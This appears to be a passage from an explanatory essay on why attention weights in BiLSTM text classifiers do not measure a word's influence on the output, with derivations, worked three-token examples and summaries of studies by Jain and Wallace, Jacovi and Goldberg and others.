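# Contextual encoder states and why attention weights differ from input influence

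## Encoders, attention weights and input influence

Attention is a component of neural networks that computes a weighted average of a set of vectors, with new weights for each input. Models that process text usually have one vector, and so one weight, for each word. Researchers often display the weights as a heatmap over the words, with stronger shading for larger weights, and present it as an explanation of the model's output. Since 2019 they have debated whether the weights can be interpreted this way.

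*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) shows a heatmap of attention weights over a negative film review. The reviewer considers leaving the theater or going to sleep, then writes "i finally watched the movie what a waste of time". A sentiment classifier gives the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the heatmap highlights "waste". The word's meaning makes it a plausible cause of the low score, but whether it did cause it depends on what the attention weight measures. Finding that out requires following the review through the model.

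### From tokens to a prediction

The model receives the text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Counting whole words as tokens, the review has $T = 51$ tokens, and "waste" is number 39. A lookup table maps each token to a vector called its embedding, $e_i$. In Jain and Wallace's film-review models, each embedding is a list of 300 numbers. The embedding does not depend on context, so "waste" has the same one in "what a waste of time" and "never a waste of time".

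An encoder then turns the 51 embeddings into 51 encoder states, $h_1$ to $h_T$. Here the encoder is a recurrent network, which goes through the text one token at a time and carries a vector along with it. At each step it combines the carried vector with the next embedding:

$$h_i = f(A\,h_{i-1} + B\,e_i)$$

Training sets the matrices $A$ and $B$, and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) adds gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, computed at every step, that control how much old content stays and how much new content enters. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, and joins their vectors at each position. So $h_{39}$ is the vector at the position of "waste", but the network computes it from the entire review.

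The classifier needs one vector rather than 51, and attention provides it. The method comes from machine translation, where Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, scored each state with a small neural network. In Jain and Wallace's notation this "additive" score is

$$s_i = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 Q)$$

where:

- $s_i$ is a single number, the score of state $h_i$;
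- $Q$ is the query, a vector for whatever the text has to match, such as the encoded question in a question-answering task;
- $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices that bring the state and the query to the same size, so that the model can add them;
- $\tanh$ squeezes every entry of the sum into the range from −1 to 1;
- $v$ is a learned vector, and $v^\top$ means that the model multiplies the entries by those of $v$ and adds up the results.

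A film review on its own has no accompanying question to supply $Q$, so the formula reduces to $v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i)$. *Deep Learning for NLP Best Practices*, a 2017 guide, gives this version for single texts. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) suggest thinking of the learned vector as the fixed query "what is the informative word".

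The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\exp(s_j)}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weighted average of the states is the context vector $c$, and a linear classifier produces the prediction $\hat{y}$ from it:

$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_i h_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c)$$

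Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. (The formulas leave out constant terms.)

The number over "waste" is therefore the weight of $h_{39}$ in an average of encoder states. The embedding of "waste" does not appear by itself in either of the last two equations. A state's contribution to the classifier's score also depends on $\theta \cdot h_i$, because $\theta \cdot c$ is the sum of the terms $\alpha_i(\theta \cdot h_i)$. For example, a state with weight 0.67 and $\theta \cdot h_i = 0.1$ adds about 0.07 to the score, while one with weight 0.24 and $\theta \cdot h_i = -2$ subtracts about 0.5.

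### How the weights came to stand for words

It was more reasonable to read the first attention heatmaps as showing relationships between words. Bahdanau and colleagues drew a grid with the English sentence along one side and the French translation along the other, and shaded each cell by its attention weight. For "European Economic Area", the row for "zone" had its weight on "Area", two words after "European", which is correct because "zone" translates "Area". Anyone who knows both languages can check whether such a grid matches words with their translations.

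Classification offers no such check, since a single output corresponds to all 51 words. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) called attention an important way to explain neural models, "at least for tasks with an alignment" between inputs and outputs, such as translation. Jain and Wallace quote that sentence as a summary of the common view but drop the qualifier. The shortened version probably describes the common view more accurately.

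Yang and colleagues, for example, used attention weights to shade the words of Yelp reviews and wrote that attention gives insight into which words contribute to the decision. But their equations apply the weights to states that each summarize the whole sentence. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) similarly describes the weight as the contribution of an LSTM state, then within two paragraphs treats it as a sign of which words are taken into account in the sentence vector.

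Recent papers still read attention weights as measures of word importance. *BanglaSentNet* (2025), on sentiment in Bangla, reports weights of 0.200 and 0.143 on the words for "super" and "good" and takes them to confirm the importance of those words. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) builds a BiLSTM with attention and prints a heatmap in which the weight falls on the words for "holier-than-thou" and "aura". It also recommends using the weights for data cleaning, arguing that high weights on place names or neutral words can expose bias in the training data. If a high weight on a place name does not mean that the name influenced the output, the cleaning will target the wrong examples.

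*Explainable Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Recording-Level Classification of Respiratory Audio Signals* uses the same additive attention over BiLSTM states but does not treat the weights as clinical explanations without further validation.

### Input influence and its two usual estimates

The reader of a heatmap wants to know the input influence of "waste", meaning how much the output depends on that token through every path in the model. Changing the token changes $h_{39}$ and also the states at other positions. The changed states then change the scores, and so all 51 weights.

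Leave-one-out importance is the more direct estimate of a token's influence. One deletes the token, reruns the whole model on the remaining 50, and compares the two outputs. The rerun recomputes everything, including the attention weights. Li and colleagues did this for sentiment classifiers, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over all test sentences that contain the word. "Waste" scored 4.579 in a BiLSTM, 3.600 in a one-directional LSTM and 2.342 in a plain recurrent network.

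Their scores can also be negative because they measured against the correct label. A negative score means that the model does better without the word. "Lacks" scored −0.88 in a favorable review saying that the film makes up in intelligence for what it "lacks in originality". Jain and Wallace record only how far the output moves, not the direction.

Gradient importance replaces the deletion with a very small change. It is the rate at which the output responds when one token's input changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for all tokens at once, where leave-one-out needs a new run for each. Jain and Wallace's definition amounts to

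$$g_i = \left| e_i \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial e_i} \right|$$

which is how fast the prediction changes as one scales the embedding of token $i$ up or down. They also block the path through the attention layer, so that the weights stay as they were. Their reason is that the heatmap shows those particular weights, and the gradient should say what a word does while its weight is the one on display. The consequence is that gradient importance in their experiments leaves out one of the routes by which a token can act, and leave-one-out includes it.

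A gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighborhood of the actual input, so it can miss much of a word's influence. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) gives the example "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In a plain recurrent network, the gradients were high for the second clause and negligible for the first. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative and confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive, so the first clause had decided the outcome. Jain and Wallace therefore do not call either estimate the ground truth. They argue only that if attention weights measured influence, they should at least roughly agree with both.

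### Measuring change and agreement

To say how far an output has moved, Jain and Wallace use total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|\hat{y}_{1k} - \hat{y}_{2k}\right|$$

Suppose a model with three classes outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for a text and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) after a word is deleted. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 0.4. The distance is half that sum, 0.2, which is the amount of probability that has moved from the first class to the other two. Identical outputs have distance 0, and outputs that put all their probability on different classes have distance 1. With two classes, the distance is the absolute change in the probability of either one.

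Attention weights and importance scores are on different scales, so they have to be compared by rank. Kendall τ is the number of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If the attention weights rank three words "waste", "time", "what", and leave-one-out ranks them "waste", "what", "time", the rankings agree on the two pairs that include "waste" and disagree on the order of "time" and "what", so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

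For the film review, τ between attention and gradient importance is 0.29. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agree on about 65 of every 100 pairs, whereas unrelated rankings would agree on 50. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that disagreement about words that hardly matter can lower τ. A text of 51 tokens has 1,275 pairs, and a pair such as "the" and "to" counts as much as a pair that includes "waste".

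### Faithful and plausible explanations

The heatmap of the film review convinces people because "waste" is the word they would have picked themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call such an explanation plausible, and call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can be either without being the other. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction and has no cause to suspect it.

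They therefore argue that neither people's judgment that a heatmap looks right nor a measured benefit to users can establish that it is faithful. They imagine a system that shades random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking heatmaps go with the correct answers, but every heatmap would still misrepresent the model. Researchers can test a heatmap's faithfulness by treating it as a claim about which inputs matter and checking that claim on the model, for instance by deleting the words it marks as important.

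In *Attention is not not Explanation*, a reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. They argue that work offering attention weights only as a plausible rationale remains valid even if the weights are unfaithful. This seems right, though researchers who publish attention heatmaps rarely say which kind of explanation they are offering. Jacovi and Goldberg add that no explanation simpler than the model will be faithful on every input, so it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and texts.

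### Why the evidence starts with BiLSTMs

Most of the early tests used a BiLSTM with one attention layer, because that was the design people were building. Explosion, the company behind the language-processing library spaCy, described the design in 2016 as a four-step formula, "embed, encode, attend, predict". In 2017, *Deep Learning for NLP Best Practices* called an LSTM with attention the standard baseline and reported a running joke that it would give state-of-the-art results on any task.

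Transformers, which use attention inside the encoder itself, have since replaced the older design in most uses, though it survives mainly in smaller and hybrid systems. Zia and Malik (2026), in *An Explainable DistilBERT–BiLSTM–Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection*, describe the shift to transformers in their field but still place a BiLSTM and an attention layer on top of a transformer. They explain the model's predictions with LIME, which estimates the effect of words by altering the input, rather than with the attention weights.

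The attentive BiLSTM is still the clearest case to reason about because it has one attention layer above one encoder. Each token position has exactly one weight, which is applied after the encoder has finished mixing in context. A transformer computes attention many times across its layers, so anyone making a heatmap must first choose which weights to show or how to combine them.

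## What a bidirectional encoder state contains

The attention weight on "waste" multiplies $h_{39}$, so what the weight means depends on what that vector contains. A single LSTM step shows that $h_{39}$ is a running summary of the text rather than a copy of the word "waste".

### One LSTM step

At position $i$, a left-to-right LSTM starts from the embedding $e_i$, its own previous output $\overrightarrow{h}_{i-1}$, and a memory vector $m_{i-1}$ known as the cell. (Textbooks usually write the cell as $c$; $m$ avoids confusion with the context vector.) It stacks $e_i$ and $\overrightarrow{h}_{i-1}$ into one vector $x_i$ and computes three gates and some candidate content from it:

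$$f_i = \sigma(W_f x_i), \quad u_i = \sigma(W_u x_i), \quad o_i = \sigma(W_o x_i), \quad \tilde{m}_i = \tanh(W_m x_i)$$

The four $W$ matrices come from training. Each gate has one number for every entry of the cell. The LSTM then updates the cell and produces its output, where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry:

$$m_i = f_i \odot m_{i-1} + u_i \odot \tilde{m}_i, \qquad \overrightarrow{h}_i = o_i \odot \tanh(m_i)$$

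The forget gate $f_i$ sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate $u_i$ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell state, and the output gate $o_i$ sets how much of the cell state appears in the output.

Suppose one entry of the cell holds 0.8 before the LSTM reads a new word. With a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.3 and a candidate value of −0.5, the entry becomes 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57. An output gate of 0.6 then gives 0.6 × tanh(0.57), or about 0.31. Most of that number comes from earlier words. Even the −0.15 depends partly on them, because the input gate and the candidate are computed from $\overrightarrow{h}_{i-1}$ as well as the new word.

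If an LSTM's output gate is near 0 for some entry of the cell at position $i$, that entry is almost absent from the output at $i$ but stays in the cell, and a later step can output it. An LSTM can therefore leave information about a word out of that word's own state and include it in the states of later words.

### Joining the two directions

The backward LSTM has its own matrices and takes the same steps from the last token to the first. The encoder state is the two outputs placed end to end:

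$$h_i = [\,\overrightarrow{h}_i\,;\,\overleftarrow{h}_i\,]$$

The forward half of $h_{39}$ covers tokens 1 to 39 of the film review, and the backward half covers tokens 51 down to 39, so the only token they share is token 39, "waste".

At either end of the text, one half of the state covers everything and the other covers a single token. The forward half covers the entire review in $h_{51}$, and the backward half does at position 1. If a text ends in a full stop, half of the vector at the full stop is therefore a summary of the whole text. A heavy weight there may simply be how the classifier uses that summary, even though it looks absurd on a heatmap. Some translation systems before attention depended on such a summary. Bahdanau and colleagues recount that a 2014 system by Sutskever and colleagues represented the source sentence by only the last state of an LSTM.

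### How far a word's trace carries

Bahdanau and colleagues called their encoder states "annotations". They wrote that the i-th annotation contains information about the whole input "with a strong focus on the parts surrounding the i-th word". They attributed this focus to recurrent networks' tendency to represent recent inputs better. They used a gated unit other than the LSTM, but the LSTM's cell update leads to the same tendency.

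Token $k$ adds $u_k \odot \tilde{m}_k$ to the cell, and every later step multiplies this contribution by a forget gate. After $n$ steps what remains of it is

$$f_{k+n} \odot \cdots \odot f_{k+1} \odot u_k \odot \tilde{m}_k$$

If the gate is 0.95 at every step, 36% of the contribution is left after 20 steps, compared with about 1% if the gate is 0.8. The word "waste" is 12 steps from the end of the film review, so 54% of its contribution would be left at the end with a gate of 0.95, and 7% with a gate of 0.8.

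These percentages describe only the direct path through the cell. A word also changes the LSTM's outputs, which affect the gates and candidates of later steps, so the network can write information about the word into the cell again after the original trace has faded. Each entry also has its own gate, so one entry can hold its value for hundreds of steps while the one next to it clears at every comma. The arithmetic therefore explains why states depend more on nearby words, but we can't use it to work out how far a trained network's memory extends.

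Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, measured how much context is used by LSTM language models, which predict the next word of a text from the words before it. They gave a trained model only the most recent $n$ tokens and recorded the rise in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts. Limiting the context to 150 tokens in news text, or 250 in Wikipedia articles, raised perplexity by only about 1%. They estimated the usable context at about 200 tokens on average. For a token's contribution to the cell state to keep even a tenth of its size over 200 steps on the direct path, the forget gate would have to average about 0.99.

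The model represented the distant part of that context much more coarsely than the recent part. Shuffling words within a 20-token window had a large effect in the most recent 20 tokens and a much smaller one further back. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect, but replacing those words with random text still hurt performance, so the model seems to retain something like their topic.

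These models were one-directional, and training to predict the next word encourages a model to retain distant words, while training to classify reviews may not. Still, a review of 51 tokens is well within the range, so length alone would not stop $h_{51}$ from carrying information about the review's opening words.

Chawla, Sahu and Anand (2017), in *Investigating how well contextual features are captured by bi-directional recurrent neural network models*, studied the two directions separately. Their networks label each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organization and so on, directly from the state at that word, without attention. Because the state consists of two halves, the score for a label is a sum of two terms, one from the left context and one from the right. The researchers replaced a context word's embedding with a random vector and measured the relative change in the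 term for that word's side.

In a BiLSTM, the word "minister" had a relevance of 112.4 for recognizing a person when it stood directly before "Margaret Thatcher", but 2.6 in another sentence where it stood 12 words before "Paul Keating". The gap was wider in a recurrent network without gates, at 239.8 against 0.2. Each score comes from a single sentence and is a ratio of ratios, which can become very large when a denominator is small. The Keating sentence also has "treasurer" immediately before the name, which could make "minister" redundant at any distance. In a cleaner test, Chawla and colleagues put increasing numbers of random words between "chairman" and the name "Josef", and the distant word again had more relevance in the LSTM than in the network without gates.

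They also noticed that "minister" scored low when it came after a name, and pointed out that it mostly comes before names in the training data. The two halves of a state can thus differ in what they contribute. The same split applies to the film-review classifier, where

$$\alpha_i(\theta \cdot h_i) = \alpha_i\left(\theta_{\rightarrow} \cdot \overrightarrow{h}_i + \theta_{\leftarrow} \cdot \overleftarrow{h}_i\right)$$

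and $\theta_{\rightarrow}$ and $\theta_{\leftarrow}$ are the two halves of $\theta$. A single attention weight multiplies both terms, so a heatmap cannot show whether the left context, the right context or the word itself made the state useful.

### Attention one word off

If the state next to a word also carries information about that word, a model could attend to the neighboring state instead and still produce the right output. Koehn and Knowles (2017) found what looks like a case of this in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. They compared attention in translation systems with bidirectional recurrent encoders to the word pairings produced by fast-align, a separate program that matches words with their translations. For each word of the translation, they checked whether the source word with the highest attention weight was the one fast-align had chosen.

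Attention and word alignment agreed for 72.5% to 78.0% of words in five of six translation directions, but for 14.9% from German to English. In Koehn and Knowles's German–English example, every attention peak appears to be one position away from the correct source word. The translations were still good.

Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift in attention from German to English. They called it an outlier, though they had seen equally large divergence under other data conditions. They also note that a bidirectional encoder informs each word's representation with the entire sentence, which would explain how a system with shifted attention can translate well. It doesn't explain why training produced the shift from German to English but not from English to German, where agreement was 77.2%. A bidirectional encoder therefore allows attention to peak away from the relevant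 word but doesn't force it to, and in translation the peak usually stays where a reader would expect it.

In translation, comparing attention weights with a word aligner's output can reveal that the attention peaks are shifted by one word. A film review has no such alignment to compare against, so if every peak in its heatmap were one word off, the classifier would just seem strange. Serrano and Smith (2019) make the general point in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that the vectors entering the attention layer "may themselves already have changed uninterpretably from the model's inputs".

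### Recovering the neighbors from a state

Researchers usually test what a state contains with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the state while the encoder stays fixed. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the state contains that information, but the model may not use it.

Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained a separate probe for each position to predict properties of words at the other positions, using 4,000 sentences for training and 1,000 for testing. As a control, they ran the same probes on context-free embeddings. The control probes did no better than chance except at the word whose property they were predicting, so any success at other positions had to come from context.

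One of the encoders Klafka and Ettinger studied was ELMo, a language model built from stacked BiLSTMs. From the state at every position in the sentence, including both occurrences of "the", they could reliably recover whether the subject was singular or plural and whether it was animate. Oddly, they recovered the subject's gender poorly from the subject's own state but well from the states of the verb, the second "the" and the object. The output gate is one possible explanation, though they did not investigate the mechanism.

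Information about a word's exact identity spread less far from the word. When the probe picked the subject from 30 candidates using ELMo's states, its accuracy was slightly higher at the verb than at the subject itself, then fell sharply at the object. When Klafka and Ettinger lengthened the sentences with relative clauses and adjectives, the general pattern held, except that the object's state lost much of its information about whether the subject was singular or plural.

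An LSTM's recurrence alone spreads word identities across positions, and training makes those identities harder to recover. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of positions away from a given LSTM state, out of about 1,000 candidates. The probes did better on LSTMs with random, untrained weights than on any of the trained ones.

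Training adds information that suits the task. Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to predict each word's grammatical role in its sentence, from a set of 1,327 tags. Probes reached 85.4% accuracy on states from a random BiLSTM and 93.1% on states from a bidirectional language model. When trained on only 1% of the data, they reached 62.0% and 83.9%. With the full data, states of the same size from a language model that ran only from left to right gave 84.9%, so including the words to the right raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

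The studies above show that states contain a good deal of information about other words. Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, measured how much a state still resembles its own word. They ran 100,000 sentences through a BiLSTM translation encoder and found each state's ten nearest neighbors among the other states. They counted how many of the words belonging to those neighbors were also among the ten nearest neighbors of the original word's embedding.

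The overlap was 18% for English and 24% for German. It was lowest for nouns, at 14% and 19%, and highest for adverbs, at 36% and 48%. Ghader and Monz describe these figures as the share of the state's information that the embedding already captures. That is too strong, because a modest shift in a vector can replace most of its nearest neighbors while leaving the word easy to identify. Ghader and Monz also found that the backward layer held more of a word's meaning and the forward layer more of its context, so the two halves of a state may differ in how closely they reflect the word.

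Recent measurements mostly concern BERT, a bidirectional transformer that mixes context through self-attention instead of recurrence. Feng, Ma and colleagues reran Klafka and Ettinger's probes in *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) with two controls, one in which the encoder received each word without its sentence and another in which the labels were random. The task was to tell sentences with an animate subject ("The turtle betrayed the judge") from those with an inanimate one ("The car betrayed the judge").

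| State given to the probe | Word in its sentence | Word alone | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 94.2% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| "turtle" or "car" | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.4% |
| "betrayed" | 96.6% | 51.9% | 52.9% |
| "the" | 94.4% | 50.7% | 51.9% |
| "judge" | 94.4% | 52.7% | 52.0% |

Feng and colleagues also compared a small Llama model, in which each state normally covers only the preceding words, with a publicly available version that other researchers had trained further with attention in both directions. The state at the first "The" predicted whether the object was animate with 53.9% accuracy in the original model, close to guessing, and 85.0% in the bidirectional version. But accuracy on the subject from the object's state fell from 94.3% to 76.6%, so gaining access to the right context weakened the states' encoding of the left context. Further training on whole-sentence similarity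 brought both figures to at least 94%.

*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) used naturally occurring sentences to train probes that predict a sentence's construction, the pattern that links a verb to its subject and objects, from the state of a single word. The probes' accuracy was near chance (25%) at BERT's first layer but above 90% from the second layer on, even when the word was a determiner such as "the". The original token, meanwhile, becomes harder to recover the more attention layers the state has passed through, according to earlier work described in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025).

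## How a word with little attention can determine the output

Encoder states contain information about words elsewhere in the text, so a word can affect the output through states that an attention heatmap labels with other words. The chain rule separates the word's effect on the output by the state it passes through.

### Three paths from a word to the output

To keep the algebra short, let the input of token $j$ be a single number $x_j$ instead of an embedding. Let each state also be a single number $h_i$, which plays the role of $\theta \cdot h_i$ in the film-review classifier. The output $y = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$ is then the classifier's score before the sigmoid. Changing $x_j$ can change every state and every weight, so

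$$\frac{dy}{dx_j} = \underbrace{\alpha_j\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_j}}_{\text{own state}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\neq j}\alpha_i\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}}_{\text{other states}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i}h_i\frac{d\alpha_i}{dx_j}}_{\text{weights}}$$

Each term is a path by which the word reaches the output:

- **Own-state path:** the word changes the state at its own position, which enters the average with weight $\alpha_j$.
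- **Other-state path:** the word changes the states that have absorbed it elsewhere in the text, and these enter the average with their own weights.
- **Weight path:** the word changes the attention weights, which moves the average even if the states stay the same.

The heatmap shows $\alpha_j$ over word $j$. This weight is one factor of the own-state path, so the heatmap omits that path's other factor and the other two paths. Bastings and Filippova (2020) object to attention heatmaps on these grounds in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They argue that attention weights describe one point in the computation, while methods based on gradients or erasure usually cover all of it, from the embeddings to the output.

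### An example with three tokens

Suppose a text has three tokens with inputs $x = (-2,\ 0.5,\ 0.1)$: a strongly negative word, a mildly positive one and a nearly neutral one. Each state contains its own token in full and the others in proportion to their closeness, with a factor of 0.8 for every position of distance:

$$h_i = \sum_j 0.8^{|i-j|}\,x_j$$

The state at the third token is $h_3 = 0.64 \times (-2) + 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = -0.78$. The other two states are $h_1 = -1.536$ and $h_2 = -1.02$. All three states are negative, although two of the three words are positive. With attention weights $\alpha = (0.04,\ 0.06,\ 0.90)$, the output is $y = -0.825$.

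Now set one token's input to zero, keep the weights as they are, and record how far $y$ moves. Because everything is linear, the change splits exactly into the parts that pass through each state:

| Token set to zero | Attention weight | Change through $h_1$ | Change through $h_2$ | Change through $h_3$ | Total change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.080 | 0.096 | 1.152 | 1.328 |
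| 2 | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.030 | 0.360 | 0.406 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.097 |

Ranking the tokens by attention gives the order 3, 2, 1, while ranking them by the effect of removing each one gives 1, 2, 3, so Kendall τ is −1. The states of the other two tokens carry 94% of the first token's effect. Without the first token, the output would be +0.503, so the word with 4% of the attention determines whether the text is classified as negative. An attention heatmap would put nearly all the shading on a neutral word.

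The weights are still a good guide to how much each state contributes. The third state has the largest weight and supplies −0.702 of the total of −0.825. The mistake is to print that weight over the third word, as if it measured the word's own influence. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, found the same difference in trained classifiers. In all their models, attention correlated notably more strongly with the gradient importance of the encoder states than with that of the input tokens.

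Trained BiLSTMs also have states whose sign comes from other words. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) calculated what the model would predict if all the attention were on a single state. For a sentence from a film review, most states, including those at neutral words, gave nearly the same probability as the full model. When the task was to distinguish world news from business news, the single-state predictions averaged 0.887. Tutek and Šnajder call this "lateral information leakage" and suspect that it happens only when the model is confident.

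### Separating mixing from size

In the example, attention weights differ from influence because the encoder mixes information between positions and because the inputs differ in size. Either factor can be removed.

Without mixing, $h_i = x_i$ and the effects of removal are 0.08, 0.03 and 0.09. The third token now ranks first, as it does by attention. The other two are still in the wrong order because $0.04 \times 2$ is more than $0.06 \times 0.5$, so τ = 1/3.

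With mixing and all inputs of size 1, the effects are 0.664, 0.812 and 0.974. Their order matches that of the attention weights (τ = 1), but their proportions do not. The third token has more than 22 times the attention of the first but only about 1.5 times the influence.

Mixing alone can also make the tokens' order by influence differ from their order by attention. If the inputs have equal size and the attention weights are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the effects are 0.816, 0.840 and 0.816. The middle token has the least attention but the most influence because it is next to both heavily weighted states.

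The complete reversal in the original example needs both causes: the first token has to be much larger than the third, and enough of it has to reach the state with 90% of the attention. Fairly little is enough, since the factor of 0.8 could fall to about 0.13 before the ranking stopped being an exact reversal.

The three effects for inputs of size 1 are also the gradients $dy/dx_j$ of the original example with its weights fixed. Bastings and Filippova distinguish such gradients, which measure the model's *sensitivity* to an input, from *saliency*, the effect that the actual input had. Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates saliency, and the estimate is exact here because the model is linear. In this example, attention ranks the inputs in the same order as sensitivity but in the reverse order of saliency. Comparing attention with gradients could therefore give either result, depending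 on whether the gradients are multiplied by the inputs, as they are in Jain and Wallace's work.

### When the weights respond to the removal

So far the weights have stayed fixed. In a real model they come from scores $s_k$ through the softmax, and removing a word can change them. Raising $s_k$ slightly increases $\alpha_k$ at the rate $\alpha_k(1-\alpha_k)$ and reduces every other $\alpha_i$ at the rate $\alpha_i\alpha_k$. Multiplying these changes by the states and adding them up gives the weight path:

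$$\sum_i h_i\frac{d\alpha_i}{dx_j} = \sum_k \alpha_k\,(h_k - y)\,\frac{ds_k}{dx_j}$$

Raising a state's score therefore moves the output toward that state's value. This has no effect if the state already equals the average, however much attention it has. A change in the input also has no effect through the scores if it shifts them all by the same amount, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them.

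In the simplest case, removing a token and its state leaves the other scores and the distances between the remaining tokens unchanged. The softmax then rescales the remaining weights by dividing each by $1-\alpha_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the removed token's weight. For example, if three tokens have weights 0.04, 0.06 and 0.9, removing the third changes the other two weights to 0.4 and 0.6.

| Token removed | Mixing, weights fixed | Mixing, weights rescaled | No mixing, weights fixed | No mixing, weights rescaled |
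|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.328 | 1.330 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.406 | 0.388 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.475 | 0.090 | 0.540 |
| Kendall τ with attention | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With mixing, rescaling makes the third token's effect almost five times as large, because its 90% of the attention moves to the other two states, which are more negative than its own. The third token now ranks above the second, and τ rises from −1 to −1/3. For the second token, the weight path slightly offsets the other two paths. The first token's effect hardly changes, because the remaining states, 0.58 and 0.5, are so similar that the division of weight between them makes little difference.

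The cancellation can be complete. Without mixing, deleting token $j$ changes the output by

$$\frac{\alpha_j\,(y-h_j)}{1-\alpha_j}$$

which depends on how far the token's value is from the average and not on how large the value is. Suppose the third input is −0.5 instead of 0.1. The output is then −0.5. Setting the third input to zero with the weights fixed moves the output by 0.45. Deleting the token and rescaling gives $0.4 \times (-2) + 0.6 \times 0.5 = -0.5$, which is no change at all. A token with 90% of the attention has a leave-one-out importance of zero.

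*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect in large language models and calls it "attention self-repair". In its example, the weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the values are (1, 1, 0). Removing either of the two large scores leaves the output at 1, because all the weight moves to the other position, which has the same value. Removing both lowers the output to 0. Such cases occurred in every input tested, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts are less certain than the finding that every input had such cases, because they depend on somewhat arbitrary cutoffs for how similar the effects of two positions must be.

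A word can also determine the output solely by changing the attention weights on other tokens. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) added four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every film review and trained a classifier whose attention could select only from these and the review's first five tokens. Attention averaged fixed word embeddings, which contain no context, but the query was computed from the whole review. A word after the fifth position therefore received no attention weight and could not affect the averaged vectors, so it could influence the output only by changing the weights on other tokens.

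The extra tokens were the same in every review, so a model that used attention to select informative words should have ignored them. But in the version that only summed the weighted vectors, positive reviews had 68.0% of their attention on "A", while negative reviews had 0.1% on "A" and 93.4% on "B", "C" and "D" together. The model had learned to encode its prediction in which tokens it attended to. Bai and colleagues think the same pattern appeared in repeated runs because the embedding of "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the other three are slightly closer to "bad".

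This model was built to make the behavior visible, and the percentages were measured on the training reviews, so they don't estimate how common the behavior is. But an ordinary BiLSTM classifier can behave the same way even without a query, because each attention score depends on a state that contains context.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should include the weight path. Jain and Wallace block it in their gradients. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) also recommends treating the weights as constants, but its reason is that the contributions of all tokens should add up to the output. The paper shows that when gradients are multiplied by inputs, the contributions generally don't add up if the weights respond to the inputs. In the three-token example, the signed contributions with fixed weights and mixing are −1.328, 0.406 and 0.097, which sum to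 the output of −0.825. With rescaled weights, they sum to −0.467.

Edin and colleagues object that holding the attention weights constant may discard crucial information. It would in the model of Bai and colleagues, where every word after the fifth would receive an influence of zero, even if it determined the output. Fixing the weights makes sense for measuring what a word contributes given those weights, but a measure of how much the output depends on the word must also include the word's effect through the weights.

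### When weight and influence must agree

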